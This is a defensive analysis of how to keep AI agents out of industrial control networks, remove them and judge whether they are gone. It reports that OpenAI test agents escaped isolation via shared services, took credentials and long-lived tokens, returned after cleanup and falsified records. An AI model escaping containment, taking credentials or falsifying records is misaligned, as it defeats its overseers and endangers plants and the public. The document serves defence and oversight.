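Taking control equipment off the open internet removes the easiest way in, and it has the best evidence of any defence here because that evidence comes from real attacks. In November 2026, hackers switched supermarket refrigeration systems in nine European countries into defrost mode. Shops threw away spoiled stock, and the attacks reportedly affected some French blood banks. *Tomorrow’s quantum threat is today’s open door* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the hackers found administration pages that should never have been public, along with known flaws and some factory passwords.

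Disconnecting a device costs little, but staff who used to log in from home then need a VPN or a drive to the site. Knowing what to disconnect is harder. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that when a contractor has remote access to a controller, the owner may not realise that the controller is exposed. Remote access also requires some device to stay on the internet, usually a firewall or VPN gateway, and hackers got in through such devices at Littleton and in Poland.

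Replacing default passwords takes even less effort. Each device needs a few minutes, and the new passwords need a safe place where engineers can find them at any hour. The five agencies want owners to turn on password protection on every Siemens controller in the affected series. Some old controllers lack this function, and a good password does little if someone leaves it exposed. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

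Multi-factor login protects against the misuse of some of those lost passwords by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical token. This matters a great deal in industry, where intruders often use stolen remote-access passwords. It also makes a stolen password less useful for keeping access, since the thief can't log in again after a restart with it alone.

Time limits offer similar protection for contractor accounts. Each account stays off until plant staff switch it on for an agreed job, and it goes off again when the job ends, so an agent that holds the password can use it only during those hours. Expiry dates matter for automated access too. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. If the tokens had expired within an hour, the agents would have had to keep requesting new ones, and each request would have been another chance to catch them.

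The plant pays for the tokens and for someone on call to open access at night. Neither measure helps if the VPN device has a flaw that lets an intruder skip the login, as Littleton's unpatched firewall may have. Automated accounts are another weak point. An AI agent the operator installed can't carry a physical token, so it normally logs in with a stored key, and anything that can read the key can use it.

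### Dividing the network

Segmentation limits where an intruder can go after getting in. If an agent reaches a billing computer, a firewall that allows only a few listed connections leaves it almost nothing to contact in the control network. The firewall also records each connection it refuses.

The evidence for segmentation is decent but indirect. Littleton's flat network shows the danger of not having it. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) recommends strong segmentation as particularly effective at keeping attackers away from OT. But nobody has published a comparison of how long intruders last in segmented and unsegmented networks. Also, the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 entered the control networks through remote connections that the power companies had set up.

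Most of the cost is labour. Engineers have to find out which devices need to communicate, then rearrange switches and cables during a planned outage. Mistakes can stop production, which is one reason many plants put the job off.

Some governments want owners to go further and adopt "zero trust", in which every user and device has to prove its identity for each connection, wherever it is in the network. In April, CISA (2026) and other American departments published a guide to applying this in OT. According to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), the Pentagon's list for OT has 105 activities, though the Pentagon does not expect most owners to complete them all. Zero trust can't cover many old controllers because they can't run the software that checks identities.

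This leaves segmentation to protect equipment that lacks built-in defences. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity for Operational Technology Networks*, a summary of official guidance, describes it as a temporary measure until owners replace obsolete products. The advice is sound, but OT equipment lasts so long that segmentation could be needed for decades.

### Cutting the link to the model

A firewall can block all traffic leaving the control network except to a short list of approved destinations. This makes the third condition, reaching the model, harder to meet, and it requires little work beyond finding out what legitimate traffic the plant needs. Johnson points out that many controllers and operator screens don't need direct outbound access.

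The best evidence of how this defence fails comes from OpenAI, whose test agents had no direct internet access but could reach shared services that did. OpenAI concluded that the restriction "proved insufficient" on its own. A plant also has shared services, such as a server that fetches software updates for other machines, so the owner has to restrict what those services can contact too.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, does the same job with hardware. In a typical design, the plant's side has only a light source and the office side has only a receiver, so data can cross the fibre only from the plant to the office. Software at each end handles the messages that would normally need a reply, so the office still gets an up-to-date copy of the historian's records.

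A one-way gateway would almost completely disable an agent whose model runs outside the plant. The model might still receive readings from the plant, but it could not send instructions back, because the gateway's light source can only transmit, and no software flaw can change that. The agent would have to bring a model inside or leave behind a fixed program.

The physical argument for one-way gateways is much stronger than the field evidence. No published case shows one stopping a long intrusion, partly because a successful block leaves no incident to report. A gateway also costs far more than a firewall rule and doesn't suit a link that has to carry commands as well as readings. The five agencies recommend one-way gateways for historian connections "where appropriate". That seems to be the right place to start, because office staff need the historian's data and have no reason to write to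 it.

People can also carry devices past a one-way gateway. Stuxnet reached Natanz on a USB drive. At one global manufacturer, Booz Allen traced 60 percent of cyber incidents of unknown origin to USB devices that insiders had brought in, according to Capra and colleagues. A USB drive could bring in a program, but it could not give an agent a continuous connection to its model.

Serial links suit connections that must carry commands, because their fixed format leaves no room for long messages between an agent and its model. The technology is old and cheap, and the Polish attacks provide evidence that it works. They also showed that a serial link protects only the connection that runs over it.

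### Limiting what can run

Allowlisting, which blocks any program not on an approved list from starting, suits plant computers because an operator station may run the same few programs for years. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend it on every engineering workstation.

Allowlisting would make it much harder to run a small language model inside the plant, because the software that runs the model would not be on the list. It does much less against an agent that runs elsewhere, logs in with a valid account and uses approved tools, as Volt Typhoon did. Someone also has to update the list whenever the plant's software changes, and an error could block a program that operators need during an emergency.

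Controllers need a different kind of check, based on signed firmware. The manufacturer digitally signs each version with a secret key, and the controller verifies the signature with the matching public key before it accepts the firmware. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character. Some controllers repeat the check every time they start (secure boot), which removes one way for an intruder's code to survive a restart.

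Firmware attacks are too rare to show how well signatures work in practice. Signature checks usually cover the manufacturer's firmware but not the program that the plant's engineers wrote, which hackers have altered much more often. The checks can also accept older firmware, because it is genuine. Hackers installed older firmware on the heating controllers in Lviv, so controllers should block downgrades to versions with known weaknesses.

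Many controllers also have a physical key switch. When it is set to "run", the controller rejects new programs, whoever sends them. Where the switch already exists, using it only requires someone to go to the cabinet, though that can mean a long drive if the cabinet is in a remote substation. This inconvenience is the main reason the defence fails. At Petro Rabigh, the safety controllers had key switches, but staff had left them in the position that allowed programming.

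### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST approved to withstand quantum computers.

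The companies named no algorithms and said nothing about firmware or industrial equipment, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that controllers check. If they do, and an attacker could use them to forge a manufacturer's signature, the controller would accept the attacker's firmware as genuine. CISA described the same danger from future quantum computers in 2024, warning that attackers could install lasting, highly privileged malware that secure boot would not detect.

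Industry will be slow to replace vulnerable signatures, and CISA expects OT to be among the last equipment to change over. A controller installed this year with a life of 15 to 30 years will stay in service until some time between 2041 and 2056. If its manufacturer fixed the verification method in the hardware, the owner can change the method only by buying a new controller. Even where an update is possible, the device may not have the memory for it. Johnson says many OT devices have less than a gigabyte.

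MITRE, an American research organisation, found that suppliers are already shipping post-quantum key exchange, which sets up encrypted connections, but that post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for the change, includes software signing among the matters organisations have to deal with.

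Governments have set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography mainly for themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) tells federal agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. In December the NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up immediately (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), but neither this nor the White House deadlines bind a town's waterworks.

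Johnson argued in November that most OT owners should fix their exposed devices first and leave post-quantum cryptography for later. He wrote that before the announcement, and waiting is riskier now that AI might weaken current methods sooner than quantum computers do. His order of priorities still looks right for equipment already in use, because an intruder who can log in with a factory password doesn't need to forge a signature. The announcement matters more for new equipment, and buyers should ask manufacturers whether the signature method can be replaced without replacing the controller. A key switch doesn't rely on cryptography, so it would still work if these methods were broken.

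### Keeping safety systems separate

A separate safety system limits the damage an agent could do after meeting all five conditions, but it removes none of them. It has its own sensors, controllers and valves for emergency shutdowns, and the ordinary control system cannot change their settings. The simplest safety devices contain no computer. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of what the operator's screen shows.

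The hack of the Petro Rabigh refinery is evidence for keeping safety controllers on a separate network, and it also shows how owners lose that separation. The safety controllers shut the refinery down, but the hackers could reach them over the network. Separate equipment is expensive, and owners are tempted to connect it so that engineers can maintain everything from one workstation.

Safety systems also protect people and machinery better than they protect the supply to customers. Shutting down a turbine may prevent an explosion, but it also cuts off the turbine's power. An agent that triggered the safety system could therefore cause an outage even if it could not cause a disaster.

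### Barriers or alarms?

Physical and one-way barriers arguably matter more against agents than better alarms do. An alarm helps only if it keeps working and someone understands it, while a barrier works even when nobody is watching. Better models may also learn to attract less attention, but they can't receive instructions through a fibre that only carries light out of the network.

The main objection is that companies keep opening paths through their barriers for remote maintenance and cloud services. Capra and colleagues write that "a busy connectivity zone" has replaced the old air gap. A barrier that exists only on a network drawing may be worse than none, because staff trust it.

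The objection is right about permanent connections but weaker for occasional ones. If a contractor needs a link for four hours a week and staff physically disconnect it the rest of the time, an agent that depends on the link can reach its model for only 2.4 percent of the week, and only while somebody has a reason to be watching. Data for a cloud service can often leave through a one-way gateway. But if the manufacturer manages the equipment from the cloud and needs to send it instructions all day, the owner can't keep that barrier and has to rely on login controls and monitoring.

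Barriers also do little to constrain an agent that the operator has installed, because the operator deliberately connects it to its model. Restricting that agent's permissions matters much more, and the allied guidance on AI in OT favours designs that give it no way back into the control network.

A rough calculation suggests that owners should have both monitoring and a barrier. If monitoring had a 5 percent chance of discovering an intruder each week, about 11 percent of intruders would still be hidden after 43 weeks. A barrier that kept out nine agents in ten would let in a similar share. Using both would leave about 1 percent inside and undetected, if the two fail independently. In practice they often fail together. A plant that can't afford one usually lacks the other, and an owner without monitoring may never learn that somebody has connected a cable around the barrier.

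So the claim holds for an agent that comes from outside and keeps its model there, but it is too strong for the other cases. Even the best barrier needs somebody to check periodically that it is still the only way through.

### Traps for AI attackers

Booz Allen reports a much larger effect from deceiving the attacking AI. Defenders plant false passwords, fake services and misleading files around the network. An agent plans its next step from whatever it finds, so the false material can waste its time or lead it away from real systems. Touching one of these decoys can also trigger an automatic response, such as cutting off the computer the agent is using.

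In *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, Sant-Miller describes how Booz Allen tested traps against automated attackers, giving each attacker two hours in a controlled network. The attackers used several AI models and several programs to run them, and succeeded if they achieved a goal such as gaining full access or stealing data. The strongest set of traps, combined with automatic responses, cut success by more than 95 percent compared with having no traps. Simple decoys were less effective. Defenders began containing an attacker within seconds of it touching a trap.

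If attackers had succeeded in 60 of 100 runs without traps, a 95 percent cut would leave 3 successes. Booz Allen publishes neither the real starting rate nor the number of runs, so outsiders can't tell how precise the figure is. A caption in the same article refers to a cut in "attacker coverage", which might mean something other than success. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) repeats the result without these details.

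Booz Allen also sells the product, called Guile, and introduced it alongside the finding, ExecutiveBiz reported. The firm chose the test and the set of traps that produced the headline number, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

The two-hour limit is the biggest problem with applying this test to persistence. The traps are partly meant to slow the attacker down, and an agent that needed three hours instead of one would be counted as having failed. An agent with nine months could tolerate that delay. The automatic responses are more promising, because an agent that stays longer has more chances to touch a trap, and one touch may be enough to expose it.

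Sant-Miller mentions no industrial equipment in the test. Traps should suit control networks fairly well, since few devices there have a reason to contact anything new. But automatic containment is riskier in a plant than in an office, because it might cut off a computer that operators need. The decoy files at the large Polish heat and power plant caught a destructive program, which is evidence that traps can work, but nobody knows how well they would work against a cautious agent that expected them.

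### What developers can do

AI developers can act earlier than any utility, by keeping agents from leaving their computers. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face intrusion is the most detailed public example. It starts with isolation, as good plant design does. OpenAI says it will run risky code in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure does not open a path to the internet. It is also restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations and preventing agents' workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

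The second part is monitoring what the agents write as they reason. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had software for this but had not run it on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

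A one-hour response would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, but it might be too slow next time because the models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control network in about 16 minutes. OpenAI says it is working towards shutting down severe cases automatically, without waiting for a person.

The plan gives less attention to credentials, although they played a large part in the incident. In July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and removed a shared login from the machines they used, but agents soon found another way out. Limits on credentials were necessary, but they could not make up for weak isolation. The company also says it is tightening access to its models' parameters, which would make it harder for an agent to copy its own model elsewhere.

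OpenAI is describing its own work, much of the plan is still in progress, and it covers only one company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the advisory firm's experts still see open questions about which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt. None of the plan's measures would apply to an open-weight model running on somebody else's computers, but they do reduce the risk from the strongest agents, which a small utility would be least able to stop by itself.

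### Who would pay, and why small utilities lag

The owners of the equipment pay most of the cost, and so their customers do too. Manufacturers and contractors would pay some of it at first, by building safer devices and using safer remote access, but they would probably raise their prices. AI developers pay to contain their own systems. OpenAI says its changes have meant significant costs and delays to its research.

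Small utilities pay more per person served because many of these costs hardly depend on size. Suppose a project to divide a network and install a one-way gateway costs $300,000. That is $20 per person for a utility serving 15,000 people, like Littleton's, but 30 cents per person for one serving a million. The larger utility also has engineers who can do the work, while the smaller one may depend on a contractor it cannot check.

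Cost discourages operators from adopting even well-established protections. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to a CISA guide from February 2026 covered by MeriTalk. These let a device check that a command really came from the control centre, but many operators still use the old versions. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* gives the reasons as cost, complexity and operational risk. Some of the reluctance comes from a misunderstanding. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that many operators thought they would have to encrypt all their traffic, which would make faults harder to trace. They can instead sign commands without encrypting them, which leaves the commands readable.

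Johnson, who has assessed more than 35 utility sites and dozens of factories, thinks fewer than 20 percent of utilities are ready for a serious penetration test. This is one tester's judgement, and the companies that hire him may not be typical. It does fit the survey findings on missing inventories and poor monitoring.

Booz Allen wants the US government to set binding deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they can contain an AI-enabled intrusion. Such a rule would create work for consultancies like Booz Allen, but voluntary advice has not been enough. Imposing binding rules is difficult for political as well as financial reasons. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in routine inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. The new monitoring rules for the electricity grid leave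 out most small sites.

An unfunded deadline might push a small utility to buy a monitoring service that it has nobody to run. Public money would probably do more good paying engineers to visit these utilities once, disconnect exposed equipment, replace factory passwords, and set up contractor access that stays off by default. After that, blocking outbound traffic should come before adding more alarms, and one-way gateways should go first to plants where an outage would do the most harm. The table roughly follows this order and ends with the measures a utility can't carry out alone.

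| Defence | Condition removed or weakened | Strength of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices off the open internet | Get in | Strong, from many real attacks | Connections the owner doesn't know about |
| No default passwords | Get in | Strong, from real attacks | Old devices without passwords, and leaked ones |
| Multi-factor login, time-limited contractor access | Get in, survive restarts and repairs | Fairly strong | Flaws in the VPN device, and automated accounts |
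| Key switch in "run" | Survive restarts in a controller | Moderate | Staff leave it in the programming position |
| Outbound traffic denied by default | Reach the model | Moderate | Shared services with their own outside access |
| Segmentation | Get in from the office network | Moderate, mostly indirect | Forgotten links and permitted remote access |
| Serial links | Get in, reach the model | Moderate, from Poland | Other cables on the same equipment |
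| One-way gateways | Reach the model, get in | Strong in principle, few field results | Remote maintenance, cloud control and USB drives |
| Approved programs only | Have somewhere to run | Limited | Valid accounts and tools already on the list |
| Separate safety systems | None, but limits physical harm | Moderate | Owners connect them for convenience |
| Traps for AI attackers | Go unnoticed | Limited, from a seller's two-hour tests | Untested over months or in a plant |
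| Signed firmware | Survive restarts in a controller | Limited | Control programs, and ageing cryptography |
| Developers' containment and monitoring | Have somewhere to run, reach the model | Limited, still in progress | Other developers and open-weight models |

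## Could an agent be removed, and could anyone be sure it was gone?

If an agent got past those defences, the plant's staff could probably remove it within weeks, but they couldn't prove that nothing was left. The agent's model might also still be running outside the plant, where only another company could stop it.

### Removing an intruder from a plant that has to keep running

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* contains some of the most detailed public instructions for removing an intruder from a network. CISA wrote it in 2021 for federal agencies, after Russian hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' network-management software. Staff work out how far the intruder got, follow a fixed order of steps to remove it, and then watch for its return.

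The order of the removal steps matters because a step taken too early can fail. If staff change every password while the intruder still controls the server that stores them, the intruder can copy the new ones. According to MeriTalk, CISA official Jermaine Roebuck said that organisations have struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that builds a removal plan for each case.

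To remove an intruder, plant staff start by listing every machine and account it could have reached. CISA tells Volt Typhoon's victims to assume that the hackers control the whole Windows network, because the group routinely copies the network's password database. The intruder still has access during this survey, so if equipment is in danger, staff have to isolate the control network before they investigate.

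An operator can isolate its control network in stages. *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with foreign partners, describes how a fictional electricity transmission company would do this. The company first blocks remote workers from the control network, then blocks remote logins by staff on its own premises. Next it cuts every link between the office and the control network, then the less important links to other companies' control systems. Finally, it isolates the control network completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each step.

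An isolated control centre can still poll its substations if it owns the links to them. If the links run over a telephone company's network, cutting them stops operators from seeing the substations, so the guide recommends strong encryption on a separate device instead. Staff also can't use the SCADA server while they rebuild it. Relays still protect the lines, but people have to read meters and operate breakers on site. Keeping one person at each of ten substations around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 full-time employees.

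Once the network is isolated, staff reset the master account that Windows networks use to validate every login. They have to reset it twice because the system also keeps the previous password. They then wipe the affected computers, reinstall them from trusted copies and change the remaining passwords. They also need to check both the settings that firewalls and routers are using and the settings that load at the next restart.

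Engineers next reload each controller's program and compare it with a copy they trust. The FBI and its partner agencies warn owners to make this check before turning a controller's key switch to "run", because that setting locks in whatever program is there, including an intruder's.

Finally, the plant reconnects. It makes sense to restore links in the reverse of the order they were cut, starting with the most necessary and ending with remote access, and monitoring closely after each. CISA leaves the decision to reconnect to senior managers, who should first hear which steps are unfinished and what risk remains.

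### How long a plant can stay isolated

In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering the critical service. CISA began a similar programme in May 2026 and recommends planning for "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Both agencies are preparing mainly for sabotage by foreign states, but isolation would also cut an AI agent off from a model running elsewhere.

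Many operators probably can't isolate and recover their systems yet. The Australian agency expects some to struggle at first, and CISA describes isolation and recovery as ways to reduce the threat "within the next few years". CISA has begun assessing individual operators, but its acting director, Nick Andersen, would not say how many.

Control systems often depend on office systems in ways that nobody notices until someone cuts the link. They may share a login server, a clock signal or backup storage. The Australian guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss what it needs from the others. Contracts and software licences can also make isolation harder, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

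Isolation creates its own risks because the plant stops receiving security updates and outside specialists can't see its traffic. Staff also carry more files in on USB drives, and the machines that scan those drives for malware may be out of date.

### Why nobody can prove that an intruder has gone

Much of the evidence disappears before anyone looks for it. Investigators can't reconstruct network traffic that nobody recorded at the time. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* gives this as the reason owners couldn't explain the faults behind many of its 2025 cases. Even with traffic logs, CERT Polska needed three months to trace one break-in.

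Some devices are also hard to inspect. An engineer can read out a controller's program, but the firmware handles that request, and altered firmware could return a clean copy. *SRLR* (2025), which proposes a way to work out a controller's logic from its behaviour, assumes that attackers can alter a controller's output without visibly changing its program. Engineers can avoid relying on the firmware's copy by comparing what the controller does with what it should do. This works only if the sensor readings are genuine, and it could still miss a hidden function that has never been active.

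Backups may contain the intruder's changes. After a nine-month stay like the one at Littleton, a utility that kept backups for 90 days would have none from before the break-in. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) recommends storing a hash of each backup, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the backup hasn't changed since staff made it, but not that it was clean then. NIST also recommends keeping printed copies of the control logic. These are slow to check, but an intruder can't edit them over a network.

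A plant can avoid most of these problems by replacing equipment instead of inspecting it. A new controller, with firmware from the manufacturer and a program that engineers have checked line by line, deserves much more trust than an old one that passed a test. Few plants could afford to replace everything, so replacement makes the most sense for safety controllers and devices that staff can't inspect.

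### How much assurance, and how long it takes

*The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025) found that organisations contained 55 percent of incidents within 48 hours. But nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to fix, because engineers have to check each device and process before restarting equipment that controls pressure, power or chemical reactions. Most of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2025 caused an outage of at least a week, and the longest recovery took about three weeks.

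CISA's guidance for offices assumes three to five days without internet access, then 60 days of tightening administrators' accounts. A plant would probably need longer, since it can rebuild some equipment only during planned outages.

After that, confidence comes mainly from watching and finding nothing. Let *p* be the chance that something survived the clean-up, and *h* again the weekly chance of discovery. After *t* weeks without an alarm, the chance that something is still there is:

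p(1 − h)^t ÷ [p(1 − h)^t + 1 − p]

If *p* is 20 percent and *h* is 5 percent, the chance that the agent is still present falls to 11 percent after 13 quiet weeks, 6 percent after 26 and 2 percent after a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why a quiet month is weak evidence that the agent is gone. If the foothold is a stolen password that nobody is using, or code in a device that nobody monitors, *h* is close to zero and even a quiet year is almost no evidence. A thorough rebuild is more useful because it lowers *p* from the start.

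A plant with good records and clean backups can reasonably become confident within a few months that an agent is gone, though never certain. A plant without them may have to choose between replacing equipment and accepting a risk it can't measure. CISA now advises operators to assume when planning that intruders will have some access to their operational technology during a conflict.

Removing intruders is harder across a whole country. In The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*, the security expert Matthew Hartman says that groups like Volt Typhoon are too deeply embedded for anyone to count on removing them soon. CISA's former director, Jen Easterly, said in 2024 that its teams had "found and eradicated" the group's intrusions in several sectors. Both can be right, because the hackers can lose access to one utility and keep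 it at others.

### Stopping the agent as well as removing its foothold

An AI agent may be easier to stop than a foreign hacking group, because in some cases a single company can switch off the agent's model. A hacking group would probably keep operating after being removed from one water works.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the plant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's servers | The AI company | Remove stolen accounts, programs and altered settings |
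| Rented or hijacked computers | The computers' owner or host, for that copy only | The same, and prepare for another copy to return |
| A computer inside the plant | The plant | Rebuild the computer and look for other copies |
| A service the operator installed | The operator or the AI company | Delete the agent's notes and check its past work |

If an AI company hosts the model, it first has to find the account the agent is using. The plant can supply the times and internet addresses of suspicious connections, and the company can look for matching activity by a customer or one of its own projects. It can then block the account, or withdraw the model if the problem is wider. This may take more than one attempt, as OpenAI found when it overlooked a version of its research model.

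The company should save its records before it cuts the agent off. The records could contain every command the agent sent and every password it used, which investigators almost never get from human hackers. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in small trials, so the plant would still need to check them against its own logs. But a list of the machines the agent touched would make the clean-up faster and more certain.

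Removing an agent requires both cutting off the model and cleaning the plant, and different organisations have to do these jobs. If the model is cut off but the stolen accounts still work, another agent or a human hacker could use them. Cleaning the plant alone leaves the model running, and OpenAI's agents were back within days of its first clean-up.

No AI company can switch off a copy that runs on other people's hardware. The owners of those computers can, but someone has to find each copy, and deleting one has no effect on the rest. If there are ten copies and investigators have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all ten is about 35 percent.

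Copies of an agent may also share information. If one obtains a plant's passwords and layout, the others can have them within seconds. Changing the passwords would make part of this information useless, but the layout would still be accurate because a utility can't rearrange its substations. Every plant the agent entered would have to close the original way in, ideally at about the same time. Otherwise an agent removed from one site might use the information it had collected before staff reached the next.

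All of this is inferred from how models run and from the incidents at OpenAI, because nobody has yet had to remove a rogue agent from an industrial network.

### Software that decides when to restart equipment

Andersen told reporters that the speed of AI was one reason for CISA's new programme. People may be too slow to contain an AI intruder, so researchers are testing software that responds by itself. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent by trial and error to decide when to restart parts of a small industrial network. The agent is a small program with no language model.

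Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm built a software replica of a plant with two operator stations, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. They attacked it repeatedly and recorded the traffic in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days. The defending agent receives only six counts of messages between parts of the network. In each period it can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset restarts the target and gives it a new password and network address.

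The agent learned by trying to keep a score low. A tank that the attacker had tampered with added 10 points per period, and a computer from which the attacker was ready to control the PLCs added 3.5. Resetting a computer added 2 points, a tank 3 and the whole system 12. After the agent had practiced in simulation for about an hour, the researchers tested it on the replica against three automated attackers. One headed straight for the tanks, one explored first and one avoided whatever the agent had just reset.

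The best version keeps 500 running guesses about how far the attacker has got. It scored close to an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. In simulation, it consistently beat a simple rule that resets a component once the expected damage exceeds the cost of the reset.

The rule depends heavily on the scores. The model deducts 10 points for a tampered tank and 3 for a reset, so the rule restarts a tank when the estimated chance of tampering passes 30 percent. At that level, about seven in ten restarts would be of healthy tanks. This may be acceptable for a water tank but not for a steam turbine, and the model does not yet include operational safety.

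*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also notes that the best version of its method updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant would not have. An AI agent that behaves in unfamiliar ways might mislead it. The paper does not test whether the method works on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

The test's greatest limitation for studying persistence is Le and Stadler's assumption that a reset always removes the attacker. This rules out footholds that survive restarts, which are what a long-term intruder wants. Each test run also lasted only 50 minutes. The results are therefore evidence that software can interrupt an attack in progress, but they provide little evidence about whether it could remove an intruder who had been there for months.

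Other researchers have reached similar results on ordinary computer networks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents defended a virtual network better than fixed rules did and came closest to human operators' performance. The agents can also handle networks of different sizes without retraining.

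*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a more cautious design, in which software adjusts monitoring, access and segmentation, but operators approve its actions and can reverse them. Waiting for approval slows the response, which matters most when the attacker is fast. A plant could reasonably let software disconnect a contractor's session or restart a spare operator screen without approval, but require a person to approve anything that stops a pump or a turbine.
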